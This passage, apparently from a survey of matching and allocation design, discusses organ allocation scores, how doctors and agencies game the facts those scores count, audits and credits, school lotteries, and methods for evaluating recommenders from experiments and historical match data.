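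The existing score already measures mostly need, so moving to a needs-based score would be a fairly small change. It would make the aim match the calculation and remove a forecast of survival after transplant that hardly affects the ranking. Adding quality of life to the score would be a larger change. The committee accepted that the risk of death doesn't fully capture need, but also that doctors lack well-tested ways to measure quality of life for this purpose.

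The recommendation on age involves a trade-off. The American and continental European severity scores, which don't give priority by age, rated the two Edinburgh age groups as equally ill. A British score of that kind would presumably give Kate and Joan similar priority if their blood tests were similar. But if older patients die sooner with the same test results, more of them will die waiting. The service would have to decide whether fairness means the same priority for the same test results or the same risk of dying on the list.

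Narayanan and colleagues don't favour simply removing age from the algorithm, because other facts about a patient often reveal much the same information. They suggest collecting better data, or letting the algorithm maximise benefit within limits on how livers are distributed across age groups. The second option would require somebody to state publicly which distribution is right.

In the bulletin announcing the end of the review, Manas named Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford to lead its implementation. Rowe co-wrote the letter about the cancer error. In a paper from around the same time, NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) described its statisticians as still helping to evaluate and implement the changes the review required. Manas gave no start date. PSC Support had reason to worry about delay. It noted that earlier changes to the scheme had gone unimplemented for more than five years, and it wanted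 doctors to keep control of the livers outside the national scheme until the new system had proved fair.

A recent change to heart allocation shows a simpler way to take age into account. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult hearts from the second week of December 2026. Under the old rules, they ranked behind adults whenever the donor was 16 or older, and doctors and families had complained that children waited five times as long. Anyone could read the old rule and object to it, whereas the age effect in the liver score came from a survival model combined with a cap, so patients had to infer it from the results.

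### Maximising life-years from donated hearts

In the United States, adults waiting for a heart fall into six levels of urgency, which depend partly on treatments their doctors choose. Distance and blood group also affect priority, and ties go to whoever has waited longest. The system doesn't predict how long anyone will live after a transplant.

Anagnostides and colleagues used national records going back to 1987 to simulate a different rule, which gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in life-years. They compare it to the British liver score, although their rule has no five-year cap. Computer scientists call such a rule greedy because it makes the best immediate choice without considering what comes next. In a simulation of the first three months of 2019, the rule gained 4,599 life-years, compared with 3,052 under the current rules.

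Most of that improvement was possible without abandoning the urgency levels. When the simulation kept them but used predicted gain to break ties and blocked transplants predicted to shorten life, the total was 4,347. The current rules are designed mainly to prevent deaths on the waiting list, so their lower total isn't surprising.

A greedy rule can still waste organs over time. *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two patients. One has blood group AB and can accept a heart from any group, while the other has group O and can accept only an O heart. An O heart arrives first, and the greedy rule gives it to the AB patient, who would gain slightly more from it. The next heart is group A, which the O patient can't use. The total gain is 10, but it would have been 19 if the O patient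 had received the first heart and the AB patient the second.

The remedy is to subtract something from the predicted gain of patients who will be easy to match later:

priority = predicted gain in life-years − value of keeping this patient on the list

Zilberstein and colleagues call the second term a potential. To estimate it, they calculated the best possible assignment for past periods in which every donor and patient was known. They then trained a neural network to rank patients for each heart, placing first the patient who received it in that assignment. The network's inputs include the patient's blood group and the mix of blood groups on the waiting list, but not information about future donors.

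They tested this on the last nine months of 2019. The table includes a composite score that American officials are considering for allocating hearts, calculated as a weighted sum of patient characteristics. Officials had not yet proposed weights, so the researchers chose ones that would increase life-years.

| Rule | Predicted life-years gained per month |
| --- | --- |
| Current US rules | 1,422 |
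| Composite score | 2,354 |
| Greedy | 3,280 |
| Greedy with learned potentials | 3,302 |
| Perfect hindsight | 3,475 |

Looking ahead added only 22 life-years a month, less than 1 percent. The greedy rule already achieved 94 percent of what was possible with perfect hindsight. Anagnostides and colleagues had found a gain of 31 life-years a month from simpler potentials based on blood group alone. They also tried holding hearts from brain-dead donors for up to two days and allocating them in groups of up to five, which added about 39 life-years a month. These gains are worthwhile if they are real, since a few dozen life-years amount to several successful transplants.

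Practical changes made a larger difference in the simulations. Considering patients up to 1,000 nautical miles from the donor instead of 500 raised life-years by about 20 percent. Making transplant centres accept every offer raised them by about 23 percent, though a surgeon who refuses a heart may have information that the model doesn't include.

The large advantage over the current rules is less certain than the table suggests. The simulator measures success with the same survival predictions that the greedy rule maximises. Choosing the highest prediction from a long list tends to select patients whose predictions are too high, and the simulation counts the excess as life-years gained. The totals also depend heavily on how researchers estimate survival. For the same nine months, the greedy rule gained an average of 1,954 life-years a month in the 2025 paper and 3,280 in the 2026 paper, although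 both papers used the same distance limit and assumed that centres accepted every offer.

Access also remained unequal under the rules that gained more life-years. Under every rule, patients with blood group O had the lowest transplant rates and the highest risk of dying on the waiting list, partly because they can use only O hearts. AB patients did best, especially under the composite score. Zilberstein and colleagues suggest that designers could add a penalty for this inequality, but someone would have to decide how many life-years to give up for more equal access.

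The blood-group example is also relevant to the dispute about age in the liver scheme. A benefit score compares getting this liver with never getting one, but a patient passed over today may get another offer. Suppose Joan has a 30 percent chance of receiving another liver in time and Kate, who can wait longer, has a 90 percent chance. Assume a later liver would help each of them as much as this one. Without a cap, giving this liver to Joan produces a combined expected gain of 11.25 + 0.9 × 27, or about 35.6 years. Giving it to Kate produces 27 + 0.3 × 11.25, or about 30.4 years.

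Joan should therefore get the liver even if the only aim is to maximise life-years, and even though Kate has far more to gain, as long as Kate's chance of a later liver is above about 71 percent. If the score keeps placing Kate behind each new patient like Joan, her chance could fall below that, and giving Kate the liver now would then be expected to yield more life-years.

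## Manipulating the facts that a score counts

A formula that ranks patients relies on facts that their doctors report and partly control. In the United States, the urgency level of a patient waiting for a heart transplant depends partly on her treatment, so a doctor who wants her to get a heart sooner may change that treatment.

Manipulating the facts that a score counts is a separate problem from reporting false preferences. Even a strategy-proof mechanism takes people's priority as given. If schools favour children who live nearby, a family that ranks schools honestly can still gain by renting a flat next to a popular one.

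### Goodhart's law and strategic classification

People usually quote Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, illustrate it with school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so counting books could help a school predict which applicants will succeed. But parents who know about the count can buy books that nobody will read, which makes the count a worse predictor.

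Hardt and colleagues model this as a game. The designer publishes a rule, and people then decide whether to change their own data to satisfy it. They do so if

cost of reaching the threshold < gain from reaching it

In organ allocation, the patient's doctor or hospital usually makes this decision for her.

Suppose a school admits children from homes with at least 100 books, a used book costs $5, and a place is worth $200 to each family. A family with 70 books will spend $150 on another 30. A family with 50 would have to spend $250, so it buys none. The school therefore admits everyone who started with more than 60 books. If it wants only those who started with more than 100, it can raise the threshold to 140.

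Hardt and colleagues prove that when costs have a simple form like this, an algorithm can learn a nearly optimal rule from past data. But a family with 101 books now has to buy 39 more to get a place it already deserved. The designer also has to know how much people will pay, because a richer family that starts with 61 books and values the place at $400 can still buy enough to get in.

Keeping the rule secret is another option, but Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from past decisions. Secrecy also makes it harder for patients to check their own scores. The public calculator that the British liver review recommended would let them do so, though it would also show doctors which entries matter most.

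Some people can meet a threshold honestly, for example by studying. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) finds that in its model, people close to the threshold prefer manipulation, which is easier but might fail, over improvement that would certainly work. Patients can't do anything like studying, because they really become more urgent only by getting sicker.

### False records in Germany and real pumps in America

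In 2012, investigators found that doctors at several German transplant centres had falsified data to move their patients up the waiting list for livers. Some had reported dialysis that never took place. Germany ranked patients by MELD, a severity score that runs from 6 to 40 and depends partly on creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function. The formula assigns a creatinine level of 4 to anyone on regular dialysis, so a false report of dialysis added about 13 points for a patient whose true level was 1. The number of deceased donors in Germany fell from 1,200 in 2011 to 876 in 2013, although the scandal may not explain the whole fall.

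The American heart case is harder to judge because the treatments were real. An intra-aortic balloon pump supports a failing heart by inflating and deflating a balloon inside the body's main artery. In October 2018, the United States replaced its three main urgency tiers for heart transplants with six. Patients on a balloon pump could enter tier 2, while stable patients with a long-term implanted pump dropped to tier 4.

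In *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026) call the resulting incentive the "device game". They cite a study by Huckaby and colleagues in which the share of patients whom doctors supported with a balloon pump until transplant rose from 7.0 to 24.9 percent after the change. If nothing else had changed, the new rule would account for about 72 percent of the pumps used afterward. Unnecessary pumps can hurt patients by causing bleeding and reducing the blood supply to other organs.

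But a new rule can also change what good care is. In *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival*, White, Song and colleagues (2026) found that the typical wait fell from 71 days to 19 for high-urgency patients who received a heart and were not on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. A temporary pump makes more sense for a three-week wait than for one of several months. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* adds that balloon pumps are easy to use, and that doctors can insert them near the shoulder so patients can walk while they wait.

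White and colleagues found that balloon pump use at transplant rose from 12 to 42 percent in this group, while the share of patients who died or became too ill within a year of listing fell from 19 to 7 percent. They describe the later patients as sicker, partly because more of them were on pumps and heart drugs. But if doctors were using pumps to gain priority, higher pump use doesn't show that patients were sicker. Measures that are harder to influence suggest that patients' health changed little. When patients joined the list, their median heart output and bilirubin, a liver test, were the same in both periods, and fewer of the later patients were on ventilators.

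The lower death rate could also be misleading. The number of patients joining the list in these tiers rose from 3,619 to 5,221 over periods of equal length. If some of the extra patients were healthier people whom doctors had moved up with a pump, the death rate would fall without anyone being safer. This can't be the whole explanation, because the number who died or became too ill also fell, from 686 to 385. But the new tiers don't contain quite the same kinds of patients as the old one, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rule.

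The registry records who had a pump, but not what each doctor would have done under the old rules. Researchers could ask specialists to review a random sample of files and judge whether each patient needed the pump, without telling them which patients were waiting for a transplant. They could also check whether pumps became equally common among heart patients who weren't transplant candidates.

Some doctors might defend inserting a pump only to raise a patient's priority. As Anagnostides and colleagues acknowledge, a doctor may see signs of danger that the tiers miss, and the pump may correct the system's mistake. This is a reasonable argument for a particular patient, but if many doctors act on it, patients whose doctors follow the rules more strictly will fall behind.

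Hospitals can influence waiting time too. In 2020, during the pandemic, officials let them keep patients on the active list while accepting only donors aged 98 to 99, so that the patients received no offers but kept gaining waiting time. HRSA (2026), the federal agency that oversees the transplant system, announced the end of this practice in its April update.

### How ratings affect which organs hospitals accept

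A national registry publishes ratings of American transplant centres twice a year. The ratings are based on deaths on the waiting list, the rate at which patients get transplants, and the share of transplanted organs that still work after a year. According to Anagnostides and colleagues, a centre with a poor rating can lose its insurance contracts or even its certification.

The survival target can make a centre refuse an organ that would help its patient. Suppose 19 of a centre's 20 transplanted hearts last a year, a rate of 95 percent. The centre is then offered a heart with an 80 percent chance of lasting a year, for a patient who has a 50 percent chance of surviving that long without it. Accepting the heart would raise her chance by 30 percentage points but lower the centre's expected rate to 94.3 percent.

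The registry adjusts for difficult cases, which would solve the problem if the adjustment were accurate, but Anagnostides and colleagues say it isn't clear that it is. The other two measures also give centres a reason to accept more organs. But a centre can improve its record on waiting-list deaths in less helpful ways, such as declining to list risky patients or removing them before they die. About 20 percent of heart candidates between 2010 and 2024 left the list for reasons other than death or a transplant. Centres listed more than a third of these candidates as too sick and nearly a third only as "Other". Many of these decisions may have been right, but the records can't show which.

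Anagnostides and colleagues also looked for signs that centres avoid risk just before a reporting period closes. Heart transplants and acceptance rates rose in May, just after the April deadline. The rise was statistically significant but small, and they caution that something else may have caused it. They describe no similar rise after the October deadline, which makes risk avoidance a less convincing explanation.

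### Kidneys that skip the list

Regional agencies called organ procurement organisations recover organs from people who have died and offer them to patients in the order of a national list. In 2020, the federal government adopted a rule for judging these agencies by how many donors they find and how many organs reach patients. An agency can save time by skipping the list and going straight to a hospital that is likely to accept the organ. Anagnostides and colleagues report that the share of kidneys placed out of sequence rose from 2 percent in 2020 to 18 percent in 2023. A New York Times investigation, republished in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025), describes a kidney that went to a man 3,557 places further down the list.

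Agencies say they skip the list to save organs that would otherwise go to waste. *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026) tested this claim using donors who had one kidney placed through the normal list and the other out of sequence. If one kidney could be placed through the list, the other usually should have been too. The number of these split cases rose from 97 in 2020 to 1,698 in 2024. Agencies also started skipping patients much higher on the list, typically at place 28 in 2024 compared with place 393 in 2020, although the kidneys' median quality score had barely changed.

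The two kidneys weren't always equally easy to place. About 58 percent of those that skipped the list were right kidneys, which have a shorter vein and can be harder to transplant. Still, Yu and colleagues found that neither quality nor timing seemed to explain the agencies' decisions. The patients who received kidneys outside the list were more likely to be white and to have private insurance, and they had typically spent 2.7 years on dialysis, compared with 4.7 years for those who received the other kidney through the list.

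The new performance measures may not be the only cause. *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions* notes that a new distance-based allocation rule arrived at about the same time. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* also mentions longer journeys and more organs from donors whose kidneys are harder to place.

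Pancreases provide a simpler example of Goodhart's law. Agencies can count pancreases they recover for research towards their donation rate. In comments on a proposed revision of the rule, the American Society of Nephrology said that the number of pancreases recovered for research had grown substantially since 2020, and noted concerns that this growth might not serve the rule's purpose.

Agencies changed their behaviour again when the government began to monitor how often they skipped the list. Anagnostides and colleagues report that out-of-sequence placements across all organs fell from 20 percent in 2024 to 9 percent by early 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* reports 15.2 percent for June 2025. Such a fast fall suggests that agencies had a choice in many of these cases.

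If skipping the list had mainly prevented waste, waste should have increased once agencies did it less. The Kidney Transplant Collaborative (2026), an advocacy group, says that the share of kidneys discarded fell in 2025. But it also says that deceased donations fell that year, and agencies may have stopped recovering some of the kidneys that were hardest to place. Earlier, waste increased as out-of-sequence placements rose, according to *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* by OPTN, the network that sets the allocation rules. That doesn't prove that skipping the list was useless either, since waste might have increased even more without it.

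An explicit rule could replace the agencies' discretion. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, predict the chance p that a patient among the first 100 on the list will accept a kidney. They set the cost of leaving a hard-to-place kidney on the list at 1 and the cost of needlessly skipping patients at β. Skipping the list is then the better choice if

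β × p < 1 − p, which is the same as p < 1/(1 + β)

With β at 0.5, the threshold is a two-thirds chance. On past data for kidneys outside the poorest-quality group, the most accurate model flagged 67 percent of the hard-to-place kidneys and 14 percent of the others. Choosing β is a judgement about fairness, though. The model was also trained on hospitals' past decisions, so if hospitals refused good kidneys to protect their ratings, it will treat similar kidneys as hard to place.

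### Hospitals that keep easy pairs to themselves

A hospital can also distort a match by leaving people out of it. Suppose a hospital has two patient-donor pairs that can swap kidneys with each other, but each could instead swap with a different hard-to-match pair at another hospital. Four patients can get transplants if the hospital registers both pairs with a kidney exchange, but only two can if it arranges the swap itself. The hospital's own two patients could get kidneys either way, and an in-house swap avoids the delay and the risk that the exchange will leave one of them out.

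In *Free Riding and Participation in Large Scale, Multi-Hospital Kidney Exchange* (2014), Itai Ashlagi and Alvin Roth found that hospitals were already withholding patient-donor pairs from kidney exchanges, and that this could prevent many transplants. In *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (2019), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues estimated that fixing the American market's failures could increase exchange transplants by 30 to 63 percent. That estimate reflects both withheld pairs and hospitals that don't take full account of what an exchange is worth to their patients.

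### Using facts that are hard to alter

Anagnostides and colleagues recommend basing urgency more on facts that doctors can't easily change. But a fact that is easy to manipulate can still be informative. Suppose 100 patients have the same test results, and 10 of them need a pump to survive the week. If the formula ignores pumps and picks among the 100 at random, the next heart has a 10 percent chance of going to one of those 10. If it puts patients on pumps first, and doctors respond by inserting 30 unnecessary ones, the chance is still 25 percent. Even a heavily manipulated measure can therefore be better than none, although 30 patients now face the risks of a pump they don't need.

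Facts that nobody can change may also be unfair to use. Age is very hard to falsify, but the British liver review recommended against using it as an unadjusted variable.

### Replacing tiers with continuous scores

With tiers, a small change in treatment can move a patient past hundreds of others. A continuous score gives each patient a number, so small changes usually have small effects. Suppose reaching the next tier has a benefit of 10 for a patient, and each step towards it has a burden of 2. Anyone fewer than five steps away has a reason to manipulate her data. If a continuous score gives each step a benefit of 1, nobody does. But if the burden of each step is only 0.5, everyone has a reason to keep going, including patients who were far from a threshold under the tiers. A continuous score that gives a fixed number of points for a pump also keeps the old incentive to use one, because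 a patient either has a pump or doesn't.

The United States introduced a continuous score for lungs in 2023. HRSA (2026) reported in June that out-of-sequence placements of lungs had increased since then, and officials were seeking comments on changes that would make lungs easier to place. The score may not have caused the increase, since these placements had been rising for other organs too. According to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026), the agency paused related work on continuous scores until the transplant network had dealt with the problem.

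### Random audits

An audit makes manipulation more expensive without discarding useful information. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, express its effect as

price of faking = cost of faking + chance of being caught × loss if caught

In their example, a loan is worth 1 to an applicant. Misreporting her assets reduces her payoff by 0.2, and earning a credential that would honestly qualify her reduces it by 0.6. If she gets caught lying, she ends up 2 worse off than if the lie had worked. With a 5 percent chance of being caught, her expected loss from lying is 0.3, so she lies. With a 40 percent chance it is 1.0, so she earns the credential. A chance of just over 20 percent would be enough to make the credential the better choice. If she had no honest way to qualify, as with medical urgency, lying would be worthwhile until the expected loss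 reached the full value of the loan, so the chance of being caught would have to be 40 percent to deter her.

Auditors sometimes accuse honest people, so more auditing isn't always better. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that the best level of auditing is the lowest one that deters faking. They also find that an organisation that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers rare checks with severe penalties, while a planner who cares about everyone prefers frequent checks with milder ones.

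Audits should work well against false records like those in Germany, because whether a patient had dialysis is a matter of fact. They work less well for balloon pumps, because auditors have to decide whether a real treatment was justified. American doctors already have to support their use of devices with measurements, but Anagnostides and colleagues think this leaves too much room for manipulation. But stricter checks could make doctors reluctant to use a pump in unusual cases where it would help. The penalty should fall on the hospital, because taking away the patient's priority would punish someone who may not have known why she got the pump.

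### Credits for hospitals

A kidney exchange can give a hospital credit for each easy pair it registers, then use those credits to favour that hospital's hard-to-match patients later. This gives hospitals a reason to register their easy pairs, without an inspector having to find the ones they hold back. Anagnostides and colleagues suggest a similar system to encourage heart transplant centres to accept more offers.

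The drawback is that two equally ill patients could get different priority because one patient's hospital had contributed more pairs. Credits for accepting hearts are riskier, since a hospital could earn them by accepting a heart that its patient would have done better to refuse. They would also have to account for small heart centres, which receive far fewer offers than large ones and so have fewer chances to earn credit.

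## Testing a proxy against later outcomes

A designer can wait for the outcomes of some matches, then check whether the ones that scored well on a proxy also turned out well. But this comparison can lead to the wrong conclusion if people's own choices decided who was matched with whom.

Suppose the developers of a dating app are deciding whether to suggest people who live nearby or people who live an hour away. In every 100 pairs of either kind, 20 are very keen on each other and 80 are mildly interested. All the nearby pairs meet, but among the distant pairs, only the very keen ones travel the hour to meet.

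| | Nearby pairs | Distant pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of becoming a couple if they meet, very keen | 50% | 40% |
| Chance of becoming a couple if they meet, mildly interested | 10% | 5% |
| Pairs who meet, out of 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Couples among them | 18 | 8 |
| Success rate in the app's records | 18% | 40% |

Distance lowers the chance of success for both kinds of pair, yet in the records distant dates succeed more than twice as often as nearby ones. A recommender trained on these records would suggest people who live further away. The app could correct the mistake by comparing equally keen pairs, but it has no record of how keen they were before they met. Collecting more records of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

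### Lotteries for school places

Many cities use lottery numbers to choose between pupils who have the same priority at a popular school. Luck alone separates winners from losers only among pupils who had the same chance of a place, which depends on which schools they ranked and where they had priority. Abdulkadiroğlu, Angrist and colleagues (2017), in *Research Design Meets Market Design*, showed how to calculate these chances and used them to evaluate Denver's charter schools, which are publicly funded but run more independently than other public schools.

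One of their examples has five pupils and three schools with one place each. The names here are invented.

| Pupil | Ranking | Top priority at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ivy | Ash, Birch | – |
| Jon | Ash, Birch | Birch |
| Kim | Ash | – |
| Leo | Cedar, Ash | – |
| Max | Cedar | Cedar |

Max always gets Cedar, so Leo always applies to Ash. There he competes with Ivy, Jon and Kim. None of them has priority, so each has a 25 percent chance. A researcher can compare pupils who have equal chances, even if their lists and priorities differ. If many pupils have a 25 percent chance, about a quarter of the strong ones and a quarter of the weak ones will win, so winners and losers start out alike on average. Comparing only identical applicants would leave nobody to compare here, because no two of the five have both the same list and the same priorities.

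The researchers found each Denver pupil's chance of a charter place by rerunning the city's match a million times for each of two years with new lottery numbers and counting how often the pupil got one. Luck mattered even at schools that didn't fill up. One charter had 147 places and made only 112 offers, but more than 100 of its applicants could have ended up there or elsewhere, depending on whether they won a place at a school they liked better. Comparing pupils with equal chances left about 2,400 to study, rather than the 464 that comparing only identical applicants would have left.

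Some pupils turned down a charter offer, and others got into a charter later without one. An offer therefore raised the share who enrolled in a charter by only about 44 percentage points. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues divided the effect of an offer on test scores by this figure to estimate the effect of attending. Attending a charter raised maths scores by about 0.42 standard deviations and reading scores by about 0.17. When they ignored pupils' chances of an offer, the same calculation gave only 0.23 for maths, so selection had reduced the estimate by nearly half.

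A city can use such estimates to check a measure that is easier to obtain, such as a school's average results adjusted for its pupils' earlier scores. The New York study of school effectiveness did this. But a lottery provides no evidence about pupils whose place never depended on it, a group that included about two thirds of Denver's charter applicants.

*Nonparametric Treatment Effect Identification in School Choice* (2021) points out that under deferred acceptance, a school's lottery can move pupils between that school and another only if they prefer the school holding the lottery. Pupils who prefer the other school, and can get into it, will never attend the first one, whatever number they draw. So the lottery can't show how a school would suit children whose families would rather avoid it, and a city would want to know that before steering them there.

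The method also needs some randomness. Some English towns break ties by distance, so two pupils with the same list and priorities can have different chances of a place because of where they live, which may also affect their results. *Breaking Ties* (2021) extends the method to schools that use test scores or similar criteria by comparing pupils close to the cutoff. In the residency match, programmes rank every applicant they want individually, so there are no ties for a lottery to break.

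### Two kidneys from one donor

Most deceased donors give two kidneys, which usually go to two different people. *Paired Recipient-based Evaluation of Survival Prediction for Deceased Donor Kidney Transplants* (Matsuura, Nemati and colleagues, 2026) uses these pairs to test models that predict how long a transplanted kidney will last. For each donor, it tests whether a model can predict which recipient's kidney will work for longer.

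The usual accuracy measure compares any two transplants in the data, including ones from different donors. A model can do well on that measure by identifying good kidneys, but this doesn't help a doctor decide which patient should get a particular kidney. A model that used only the donor's age could beat chance on the usual measure, but would do no better than chance on the paired measure, which compares transplants from the same donor.

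Matsuura and colleagues tested five models, ranging from a simple statistical one to neural networks, on American transplants from 2000 to 2016. All five picked the right recipient about 60 percent of the time, while always picking the older recipient was right 57 percent of the time. Compared with choosing at random, using a model added about two years of kidney function per transplant, little more than the roughly 1.6 years added by choosing the older recipient.

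These gains overstate what a transplant service could expect, because real services don't choose at random. The researchers also had to estimate how long the kidneys that were still working would last, so part of the gains comes from another survival model's estimates.

The larger problem is which pairs the researchers could use. Only 11,952 of the 55,759 pairs showed which kidney had lasted longer. In most of the others, both kidneys were still working when the records ended, or a patient had died or dropped out of the data too soon. The study doesn't count death with a working kidney as a failure, which may favour older recipients. Suppose an older man dies after eight years with his kidney still working. If the other recipient's kidney failed after six years, his counts as the one that lasted longer. If it failed after twelve, the researchers leave the pair out, because nobody knows how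 long his would have lasted.

The paired method comes close to showing two outcomes for one organ, which is rare in match data, but it shows only one outcome per patient. It doesn't show how long either patient would have lived without the transplant, so it can test a forecast of how long a kidney will last but not a forecast of benefit like the one in the British liver score.

### Experiments in which people compete

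Companies usually test a new recommender with an A/B test, giving it to a random half of their users. This works badly when the two halves compete. Suppose 100 job seekers want 10 jobs, and a site gives better advice to 50 of them. The advised group gets 7 jobs and the other group gets 3. In the test, the advice appears to more than double a person's chances, but if everybody received it, there would still be only 10 jobs.

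The test can also understate the benefit if the advice leaves the other group with fewer rivals, as may have happened in the Danish job-advice experiment.

Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026), in *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, faced this problem at Wantedly Visit, a Japanese job platform where recruiters send messages to candidates. The old system ranked candidates by their chance of a match. The new one boosted candidates who had recently received fewer than three messages, because they were more likely to stop using the site. The researchers randomly assigned about 6,000 recruiters to one of the two systems for four weeks, then checked which candidates had stopped logging in.

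But recruiters in the two groups saw many of the same candidates. About 20,000 appeared to each group, and roughly 14,000 of those appeared to both. The odds of leaving were 4 percent lower among candidates whom the new system had shown to someone, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.128). When the comparison was limited to candidates who appeared to only one group, the odds were 5 percent lower, but the smaller sample made the result even less certain (p = 0.223). Excluding the shared candidates also doesn't fully solve the problem, because those who remain are probably the less visible ones.

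Assigning whole regions, as CoupLink did, avoids most of this. The comparison then includes any harm to those who lose out. The cost is a much smaller effective sample. If people in the same city resemble each other, each additional person there adds less information. The usual approximation is

effective sample = number of people / (1 + (people per city − 1) × similarity)

where similarity is the correlation between two people in the same city. With 40 cities of 1,000 users each and a similarity of only 0.01, 40,000 users are worth about 3,600 independent ones.

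With a handful of regions, luck is hard to rule out. There are 20 ways to pick three regions out of six, so even if a new system does nothing, there is a 1 in 20 chance that the three regions that get it will happen to be the three that do best. CoupLink's rollout changed a single region, which made luck even harder to rule out. People also commute, date and apply for jobs across regional borders, so a new system in one region can affect outcomes in others.

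The Danish experiment avoided part of this trade-off by varying both who received advice within a region and how many people there received it. This design needs many regions and a very large number of people, which a national employment service has and most dating apps don't.

### Predicting late outcomes from early signals

Even a well-designed experiment may end before the outcome arrives. A surrogate index is a way to estimate the late outcome sooner. Researchers take older records that contain both early signals and the late outcome, and fit a model that predicts the outcome from the signals. They then apply the model to everyone in the new experiment:

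estimated effect = average prediction with the change − average prediction without it

Suppose that in a dating app's old records, 20 percent of pairs who exchanged at least ten messages became couples, compared with 2 percent of other pairs. A new feature raises the share of pairs who reach ten messages from 10 to 15 percent. The index predicts that the share who become couples will rise from 3.8 to 4.7 percent.

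Early signals give the right estimate of a feature's effect on the outcome only if they capture that whole effect. This means two pairs with the same signals must have the same chance of becoming a couple, whether or not they had the feature. The past relationship between signals and outcome must also still hold.

Now suppose the feature is an AI tool that suggests replies, and it keeps some conversations going between people who aren't very interested in each other. If the extra pairs who reach ten messages still have only a 2 percent chance of becoming a couple, the true share of couples stays at 3.8 percent and none of the predicted gain occurs. Ten messages used to indicate interest because writing them took some effort, and the tool has removed that effort.

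Similarly, women in their thirties on the Japanese marriage platform IBJ received about as many requests to meet after a birthday as before, but those requests led to fewer engagements. An index built on requests alone would not have shown this drop, while one that also included first meetings would have shown most of it. This is a good reason to combine several signals, including those from the latest stage available.

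The Wantedly experiment had weaker evidence for its signal. Candidates who received few messages were more likely to leave, but a half-hearted job seeker with a thin profile might attract few messages and also lose interest, and sending that person more messages might change nothing. Ute and colleagues acknowledge that the link is predictive and may not be causal. They also didn't check whether the boosted candidates received more messages or matches, so the trial can't show which step failed, if one did. Leaving a job site is also an ambiguous outcome, since some people leave because they have found a job.

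A company can test a surrogate index by continuing to follow both groups after an experiment ends, then comparing the predicted effect with the real one. It would need to do this for several kinds of change, because an index that worked for a new ranking formula could still fail for a tool that writes messages.

### Learning from incomplete match data

Platforms have far more old records than experiments, so researchers have looked for ways to correct the records. The methods below are promising, but their published tests used only simulated or historical data, so none of the methods chose matches for live users in those tests.

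One way to correct for who was shown to whom is to weight each recorded pair by 1 divided by the chance that the system would show it, as Kawamura, Udagawa and Tateno (2025) do in *Counterfactual Reciprocal Recommender Systems for User-to-User Matching*. Suppose an app showed 500 of 1,000 possible pairs that included a popular person, and 50 of 1,000 that didn't. Each recorded pair counts as 2 pairs in the first group and 20 in the second, so each group counts as 1,000 pairs.

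The weights can't help with pairs that the system had no chance of showing. They also make results unstable, because one chance like between two people the app almost never shows to each other can count hundreds of times. To reduce this instability, Kawamura and colleagues limit the weights and divide by their total. In simulated data, their method raised the share of users who appeared in at least one other person's top ten from 50 to 76 percent, with slightly better accuracy. The gains were much smaller in their two real datasets, which aren't much like dating app data. One recorded who had written papers together, and the other recorded which members of a review site trusted each other.

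Hayashi, Goda and Saito (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Matching Markets*, use similar weights to estimate how many matches a new ranking would produce from records of the old one. Matches are rare, so weighting them directly gives very noisy estimates. Messages from recruiters are more common, so the simpler of their two methods weights those and uses a model to predict the replies. Each recorded recommendation contributes

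(new chance of showing the candidate / old chance) × message sent (1 or 0) × predicted chance of a reply

They tested this on records from a past A/B test at Wantedly Visit, where they could compare the estimates with what had happened. Their methods were generally more accurate than the standard ones, but the methods with the smallest errors weren't the best for picking the better ranking. One standard method overestimated how well the new ranking would do, and because the new ranking was in fact better, this error favored the right choice. The formula treats each recommendation separately. If the new ranking showed one candidate to fifty companies, her chance of replying to each would probably fall, but records from the old system might not show this.

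It can also be unclear which recommendation led to a match. If a site shows a candidate to a recruiter and the recruiter's vacancy to the candidate, one of those recommendations might have been enough. Yang and colleagues therefore estimate the chance of a match separately for different combinations of recommendations to the two sides. They tested this method on past data from recruitment and dating.

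Another approach, matrix completion, estimates how well matches that never happened would have worked. It uses a table with a row for each type of worker, a column for each type of job, and a score in each cell for how well the two suit each other.

| | Bakery | Warehouse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooks | 8 | 4 |
| Drivers | 6 | ? |

If a single hidden factor explains all the scores, drivers should also do half as well in the warehouse as in the bakery, so the missing score is 3. Real methods allow for several hidden factors and for random error.

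The standard theory assumes that whether one cell is filled doesn't affect whether others are. Matching breaks this assumption because a worker who takes one job can't take another at the same time. Tang, Chen and Xu (2026) prove in *Match Made with Matrix Completion* that a standard method still works in this case. They also tested it on past employment records of American software engineers, sorting workers and companies into 50 groups each and scoring how often a job lasted more than six months. The method's errors were 44 percent smaller on average than those of a method that mostly averaged the available records.

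However, the "true" scores in that test were averages from the employment records of engineers and companies that had chosen each other. The test shows that the method can reconstruct those records from a small sample, but not that engineers would stay as long at one of those companies if a platform assigned them there.

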